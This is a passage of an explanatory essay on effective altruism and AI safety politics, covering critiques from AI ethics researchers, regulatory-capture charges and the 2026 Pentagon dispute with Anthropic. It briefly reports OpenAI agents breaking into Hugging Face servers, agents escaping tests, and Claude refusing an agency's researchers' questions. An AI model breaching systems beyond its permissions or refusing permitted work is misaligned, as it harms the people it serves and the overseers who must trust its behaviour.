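Other writers accept some of the movement's conclusions but reject its philosophy. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* finds much of the thinking absurd, but warns readers not to conclude that AI is therefore safe. In Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026), a columnist thinks the risk of extinction is probably tiny and still welcomes a slowdown, because AI could easily cause smaller catastrophes. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* sees the movement as a moral excuse for the very rich, but grants that its humbler members often fund worthy projects.

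Some attention to the movement is not praise. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for almost 20 years, writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that he now takes them seriously because they have become too consequential to ignore. The subtitle is "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

### Whether the alarm would have come anyway

Nadav Brandes, the geneticist AFP interviewed for the Khaleej Times article, said that without "those pioneers" nobody would take AI risk very seriously even today. That is hard to believe. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, points out that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might threaten their makers. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him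 a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Journalists would have listened to him even if effective altruism had never existed.

The systems' own behaviour also caused alarm. Common Dreams traces the growth of public concern to the disclosure of the breach in July. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, says the attack is the only reason outsiders know about the severe failures inside OpenAI. Hugging Face would have noticed intruders on its servers no matter who had been writing about AI beforehand.

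But it is hard to separate the scientists from the movement. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, among the most prominent computer scientists to warn about AI, set up a research centre in 2016 with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Hinton hosted the lectures in which Christiano gave his forecast. Yoshua Bengio praised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to a post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) marking the book's first anniversary. All three could have reached their views unaided, but the movement gave them money, colleagues or a larger audience.

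The wave of alarm in September 2026 owed more to the movement. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a long-standing member of the network, which helped to publicise his resignation, rather than an ordinary programmer who had become frightened by his work. Goertzel means this as a criticism, though he accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. If he is right, his account is also evidence that effective altruists and rationalists made the alarm spread faster.

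Lawmakers had several reasons to listen by then. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar of Texas that AI could threaten humanity's survival. After the breach and Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting that Soares had arranged with just one, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do.

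Effective altruism probably did more to prepare people for AI risks than to make them worry. Without the movement, OpenAI's agents might still have broken into Hugging Face, and Congress might still have held hearings. But OpenAI would have had fewer outsiders to call on with years of experience studying how such agents misbehave, and lawmakers would have had fewer draft rules to start from.

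## Objections from AI ethics researchers and the political left

AI ethics researchers study harm from AI systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or matches faces for the police. Many were criticising AI companies years before ChatGPT, and most want governments to regulate those companies more strictly. They disagree with effective altruists about which dangers should come first and who should decide, and much of the political left sides with the researchers.

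### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers can measure a harm like this, name the company responsible and propose a remedy, but they complain that politicians who could act on it talk about extinction instead.

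Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who later sat on Governor Newsom's panel, argued in *Science* in 2023 for a "sociotechnical" approach to AI safety, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. In their opening, which the Social Science Research Council reproduced in *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

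Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the complaint through a satire about drones. Regulators spent years on dull risks such as collisions with passenger jets. Greenwood imagines them instead paying recent graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs with thumbs that fly drones into people, while experienced aviation experts lose their jobs. Greenwood assumes that dangerous AI is about as likely as a dog with thumbs, which is the point in dispute, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. But experts on discrimination or privacy can still lose work and influence to newcomers, even if the newcomers' fears are reasonable.

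Two other critics look for the shift in legal texts. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which covered mass casualties and comparable disasters. *AI Safety* (Deepak P, 2024) gives the example of software that rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her sex or race. She may never find out, because nobody has to explain the decision to her. The company could call the program safe after testing it thoroughly against hackers.

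Defenders of the movement usually cite an experiment in reply. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one newspaper's style, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

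The table shows how much the existential-risk items changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, out of 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, out of 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, out of 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
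| Impact of immediate harm, out of 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories pushed other worries aside, the last three rows would show falls. The only fall is the 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that study, so at the usual 5 percent threshold one or two would have looked significant by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. It also did not reappear in the larger third study, whose figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. In the table, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second clearly survived the correction.

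This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. But participants answered right after reading five short items, which is very different from years of news coverage. They came from an online panel that the researchers balanced for gender and ideology, but such panels don't represent the whole public. The main questions also let people call every risk serious without choosing between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

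People can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a legislative committee can't spend the same day on both bioweapons and hiring software, and a grant for one research project can't fund another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiment, which doesn't show what happened to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Legislators could have dropped a discrimination bill even if voters cared about discrimination as much as ever.

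The evidence about governments is mixed. At Britain's 2023 AI summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers from frontier models, and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on present harms. But President Biden's executive order that autumn covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as frontier models, and Vice President Kamala Harris told an audience in London that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) was not reassured, because Harris's speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

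Deepak P thinks talk of AI safety had already changed the EU's AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, whereas in a December 2023 press release the European Parliament promised that AI itself would be safe. But the press release has no legal force, and between those dates the Parliament won a ban on compiling facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and a requirement that some organisations assess how an AI system would affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's protections against present harms grew during the months when fear of extinction was most in the news.

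California is harder to judge. AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, died without a final vote in the same week of August 2024 that legislators passed SB 1047. SB 1047 may have used up time and goodwill that AB 2930 needed, but business groups had opposed AB 2930 anyway, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that September, on subjects such as deepfakes. Committee calendars and interviews with legislative staff could show whether one bill crowded out the other.

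Private funding for AI safety probably did little harm to AI ethics research. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Without their interest in AI risk, Moskovitz and Tuna would probably have bought more malaria nets rather than funded studies of facial recognition. The objection is stronger for public money and universities, where a new safety institute and a study of welfare software may compete for the same budget or researchers.

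Outside the richest countries, extinction hardly features in government talk about AI. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Economic development dominated nearly all of them. Officials who discussed risks mostly mentioned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan want more attention paid to long-term dangers. They coded the texts by hand, and another reader might score some of them differently. Still, in these countries, enthusiasm for growth is much more likely than fear of extinction to compete with concern about present harms.

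According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, takes its title from the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. But the ethics researchers were asking how much attention such a harm deserves, which the principle doesn't determine.

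### A small group's priorities

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk themselves, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had decided what counts as a catastrophe for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology as far as it could. Under that definition, a peaceful world that stayed at today's level of technology for a million years would be a catastrophe, even though many people would be happy with it. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider public to have a say in which futures to avoid and what risks to accept.

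The group's make-up adds to the objection, since EA survey respondents are mostly white men in their early thirties. According to a workshop report from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, community advocacy groups are missing from much of the work on AI safety, although they may know a good deal about how AI affects the people they represent.

Critics on the left focus more on money. The New Republic argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists say they want to help distant strangers, but their money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. One of its examples is Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, which hired Caroline Ellison after her conviction for her part in the FTX fraud.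 Two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars more.

Some of this criticism applies to all large-scale philanthropy. Rob Reich, another member of Newsom's panel, argued in his book *Just Giving* (2018) that big foundations exercise power without answering to voters, and that tax deductions make the public pay part of the cost. The Ford Foundation, which supports AI ethics groups, is also a private institution with unelected trustees. And a donor who pays for a draft bill still needs elected legislators to pass it, which those in California and New York did after cutting the clauses that AI companies disliked most.

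Jacobin's charge of circular giving also leaves out a lot of money. Singer writes that effective altruists, through evaluators such as GiveWell, have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. Safety grants, however, often do go to people who already share the donor's outlook, because few others have applied to work in the field.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment supports the movement against the charge of distraction, but on this point it supports the critics. Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Donors who put extinction first are therefore not simply doing what the public wants. They can reply that they fund what others neglect, so their priorities should differ from the public's. That is a good reason to make private grants, but a weaker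 reason for a legislature to adopt the same priorities.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. A group that fears extinction therefore has a practical reason to campaign on present harms, but voters might feel misled if they later learned that extinction was its main concern.

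### Troubling roots and implications

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four broadly look forward to technology that will transform human beings and carry them or their descendants into space. In a 2024 paper, presented on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. They trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

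The claimed link to eugenics has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other changes would overtake it. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. Gebru and Torres argue that racist and ableist attitudes persist among people building AGI, and that the systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

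In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers people who want opposite policies. Marc Andreessen, the investor who helped fund Leading the Future, wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Both have written enthusiastically about what technology could do for humanity, so the label fits both, but readers can't use it to predict either man's view of a safety bill.

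An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is right. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. The history is a reason to check the movement's conclusions for prejudice, but it doesn't show that they are prejudiced.

Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do, but a system meant to do anything has no specification to test against. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead. Safety evaluators partly address this problem by testing for particular dangers, such as help with bioweapons, but they can still miss dangers nobody thought of.

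Some of the movement's conclusions trouble people regardless of where the ideas came from. In 2013 Bostrom made the longtermist calculation that, if the future has room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Wrongful arrests and lost jobs count for almost nothing compared with that figure. The same year Nick Beckstead, who later co-founded one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. His reason was that people in rich countries innovate and produce more.

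Other things are not equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country, and effective altruists have sent a lot of money there. But this defence depends on prices, and if they changed, the argument would favour the rich. Many people would reject it for that reason alone. The Economist's leader, in the Hindustan Times, adds that this way of thinking plays down duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family.

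Sam Bankman-Fried took the reasoning unusually far. Torres notes that MacAskill took him to lunch in 2012 and later became his moral adviser. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. He said he would, with some caveats. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent, but the chance that anyone is still alive by then is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

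Most people would refuse that bet, and effective altruism doesn't require anyone to accept it. Safety rules would forbid a similar bet, in which a company gambles with everyone's lives because the expected gains are large.

Critics also fear what people might do to prevent an outcome they consider infinitely bad. In Time magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how to enforce a treaty, and states do sometimes threaten force for that purpose. Still, someone who misjudged the danger could start a war over it. No law that has come out of the movement's work contains anything similar, and legislators can adopt its proposals for incident reporting without endorsing airstrikes.

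### Whether the field checks its own work

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how AI safety researchers produce and share knowledge. It concludes that the field's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might read that AI risk is the most important problem to work on, win a grant from a foundation that agrees, and post a forecast on a forum whose readers had similar training. The foundation's staff might then cite that forecast when they choose the next grants, so people could repeat a mistake several times without anyone being dishonest.

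Dependence on a few donors can discourage researchers from criticising effective altruism (EA). When Cremer and Kemp published their paper, Cremer wrote on the movement's forum that some colleagues had feared they or their institutions would lose EA funding because of it. She suggested breaking up the large funding bodies and reducing organisations' reliance on them.

Effective altruists do pay for criticism, though. In 2022 they ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for critiques of the movement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two top awards went to economists who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other went to a critic of a well-known argument for sudden, uncontrollable AI progress.

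Prizes are a limited check because the foundation sets the question and picks the judges, which is partly why Ahmed and her colleagues include them in the loop. An experiment that could embarrass its authors is better evidence. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with them. METR published the result, although it suited sceptics far better than people warning of rapid AI progress.

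Publishing an awkward result doesn't show that donors act on it. A stricter test would be whether funders have cancelled a programme or backed a rival theory because an outsider persuaded them. Grant databases list what a foundation paid for but rarely why it stopped funding it. Coefficient Giving could answer part of the objection by publishing the reasons for such decisions, including cases where its critics were right.

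### Joint work and agreement without a shared theory

Members of the two camps have worked together for years. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). A later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* starts from the goals for AI that the two groups share. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its letter calling for a pause, has also campaigned alongside human rights activists for limits on autonomous weapons.

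Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, opposes broadening the definition of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes him calling it "totally absurd" to put the survival of civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures under the same heading. His example is slanted, since a broader definition would also cover more serious harms, such as wrongful arrests. But if "safety" covers every possible harm, it is harder to tell what a safety institute is for.

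Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way for researchers to cooperate without settling such arguments. They borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas fear that if researchers quarrel in public, politicians will treat them as rival interest groups and ignore both sides.

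Incident reporting shows how safety and ethics researchers might reach such an agreement without having to agree on the odds of extinction. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, as part of an agenda meant to cover both present and future risks. A safety researcher wants the reports because an agent that escapes a test today may be an early sign of something worse, while an ethics researcher wants them because people wrongly refused a job or benefit by software usually can't see that the same thing happened to thousands of others.

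They would still have to agree on the text.

| Choice in drafting the rule | What a safety researcher needs | What an ethics researcher needs | A rule that both could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Loss of control, stolen models, near misses | Discrimination, wrongful arrests, wrongly refused benefits | One list that includes both |
| Who has to report? | Frontier developers | Also employers, police and public agencies that use AI | Separate duties for developers and users |
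| Who can read the reports? | Officials, as quickly as possible | Journalists, researchers and the people harmed | Officials first, then a public version |

Existing laws define AI incidents differently. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in terms of catastrophic risk, injury and loss of control, so discriminatory hiring software would not qualify. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates therefore both have a reason to defend the EU's definition when companies lobby to narrow it.

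Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can fail if the two sides settle for a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything, or discover later that they had different limits in mind. In this case, the most likely disagreement is over secrecy. A safety researcher might accept confidential reports, as in California, but an ethics researcher who wants to help victims sue would gain little from reports they can't see.

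The old dispute could also return inside the agency that receives the reports. Suppose it gets 10,000 complaints about discrimination in a year and three reports of AI agents escaping their tests. If the same ten people handle everything, they may leave the three reports unread, or they may delay the complaints for months while they investigate the escapes. The legislature could avoid this by giving each kind of report its own staff and budget, but it would have to decide how much each deserves.

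## The charge of regulatory capture and the Trump administration's campaign against the movement

Many technology investors and allies of President Trump have almost the opposite complaint to the ethics researchers', that safety rules would restrain AI companies too much. They suspect the largest companies want the rules anyway because smaller rivals would suffer more. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this purpose. In 2026 administration officials added a cruder charge, that effective altruism is un-American.

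### How safety rules could favour large companies

A fixed compliance cost is hardest on small firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law makes every developer spend $2 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports. That is 10 percent of revenue for a startup that earns $20 million, but 0.01 percent for a company that earns $20 billion. The startup might have to lay off several engineers to cover the cost.

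Legislators in California and New York dealt with this by exempting companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties. The table shows the same hypothetical cost with such an exemption applied.

| Annual revenue | Share spent without an exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
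| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, no company pays more than about 0.4 percent. Exempt firms can still face some costs, since a bank that buys software from a startup may ask for the same safety reports it gets from a large supplier, and legislators could later lower the revenue threshold.

Licences would give established companies a bigger advantage. While officials review a newcomer's first model, its older competitors can keep selling their approved models. Large firms can also spare staff to advise the regulator on what counts as a safe model, and they may base that advice on their own models. Sam Altman's support for licensing in 2023 fits the capture theory better than anything in the state laws, because OpenAI was then the market leader.

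Limits on open models would remove a different kind of competitor. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without paying its developer. In July 2026, 25 companies published a letter in support of open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reports that critics accused the company of quietly lobbying to restrict such models and so hobble its Chinese competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His denial doesn't cover rules short of a ban, which could still be hard for open developers to meet. For example, a company that keeps its weights private can comply with a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, but an open model's developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

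### The companies that opposed the bills

Large AI companies have opposed safety bills, which is evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since one would expect companies to support bills that protected them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president later gave millions of dollars to the super PAC that attacked the author of New York's RAISE Act.

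A defender of the charge can answer that it concerns Anthropic alone, but it is hard to find a competitor that SB 53 hurt much more than it hurt Anthropic. The comparison matters because a company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Anthropic had already published a safety framework when California made frameworks compulsory, but so had OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the law spares startups its main duties.

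Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 also fits the charge of regulatory capture poorly, because the amendments it sought made the bill less demanding for every developer. Lobbying by the company for fewer exemptions, or for a technical standard that only its own models could meet, would be better evidence of capture.

### From Marc Andreessen to David Sacks

Andreessen made the accusation in June 2023, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made more money when the legal shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government protected a few approved companies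 from startups and open models. He added that people who take salaries or grants to spread alarm are probably bootleggers too.

The idea has some merit, because a sincere effective altruist can still help to pass a law that enriches somebody else. But it applies equally to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he may believe every word of his essay and also profit if legislators act on it.

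David Sacks, another venture capitalist, repeated the charge from inside the White House. On 14 October 2025 he replied to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described his mixture of optimism and fear. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills that year, many of them on subjects such as fake sexual images and chatbots for children, and Anthropic could have had little to do with most of them.

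Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. A week later his chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, while minimising harmful ones. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to damage them. This only partly answers the charge, because most of those customers build products on Claude, while the startups Sacks had in mind might want to compete with it.

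Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, also defended Anthropic. His support is somewhat more credible because he had helped fund Anthropic's main competitor, but he was also a prominent Democratic donor, so the administration had little reason to listen to him.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the $1 billion figure

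In November 2025 Sacks went further, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with effective altruist donors had created public distrust of AI with "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher who has spent years mapping the field. Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and argues that much of their money comes from four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion and calls the result a top-down movement.

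The total is plausible. Open Philanthropy alone had spent more than $330 million by October 2023, and the Future of Life Institute reported a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin worth about $665 million. Together these come to almost $1 billion, but only the first figure measures spending. The second is the value of the coins on the day the institute received them, and they could not affect anybody's opinion until the institute sold them and spent the proceeds.

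Roytburg's account gives no start or end date for the $1 billion, which matters because the giving has grown so fast. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be $100 million a year, and over three years more than $300 million. The account also describes the money's purpose as studying or reducing existential risk from AI, which covers far more than publicity. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical research, a field that includes studying what happens inside neural networks and does little to alarm voters quickly. To show how much propaganda the donors bought, someone would have to separate spending on advertising, media training and campaigns from spending on research and fellowships, and nobody has published such a breakdown for the whole map.

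As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited figures showing that 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's *AI Index* reported in 2025. The same survey found 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, where effective altruists have spent far less. It also found that the American share had risen by four points since 2022, while donors were increasing their spending. China's government promotes AI and censors the press, which could explain part of the gap between China and the United States.

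Surveys by the Pew Research Center give Sacks more support. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared shortly before the 2023 survey, but so did ChatGPT, which gave tens of millions of people their first direct experience of the technology. The movement's campaigns may well have added to the concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests they could.

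People's stated fears are probably the best guide to where those fears came from. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* likewise says that campaigns against data centres have so far been mainly about local costs, even though the center would have reason to claim those voters for its own cause.

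The Stanford Review later made a version of the same claim, alleging a "premeditated effort" in October 2026. Campaign groups do plan their campaigns, and readers should know who pays for them, but planning a message is different from creating the worry that makes people receptive to it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's fight with Anthropic escalated in early 2026 over a military contract rather than a safety bill. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic. It then sought the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans would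 violate fundamental rights.

Neither reason depends on effective altruism or on a belief that AI might cause extinction. A general could doubt a language model's reliability without knowing about the movement, and civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades. Pete Hegseth nevertheless treated the limits as ideological. According to Fortune (2026), he said in a January speech at SpaceX that the department's AI "will not be woke", and he gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its conditions.

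Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. His post, reproduced in full in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War*, accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". Nolan and Forlini quote the first phrase beside the September posts without dating it, so readers could easily mistake it for part of the later campaign.

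Hegseth's post also contained a serious argument. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that elected leaders should make such decisions instead of "unelected tech executives". A commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will work when lives depend on it. But the Pentagon could decline Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, and by May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is different from controlling what the army does. The designation went beyond refusing to buy, because Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

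The two sides also disagree about how broad the exceptions are. Anthropic described them as narrow and said that, as far as it knew, they had never affected a mission. In a CNBC interview that November, Michael said the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The draft contracts could show which description is right.

The direct financial loss was small. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho compare the $200 million contract with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May. The contract would be about 0.4 percent of that. Claude also became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth's announcement. But some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models, and others waited to see what would happen.

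The government continued to treat Anthropic as both important and dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for all customers, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

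### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had made its designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law | 2018 supply chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
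| Does the law require hostile intent by the supplier? | Yes | No, said the majority; yes, said the dissenter |
| Effect | Contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work | The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had acted because they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

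The appeals court asked a narrower question, whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found it enough that the model might fail during a mission, whatever Anthropic intended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after installation. The court still thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

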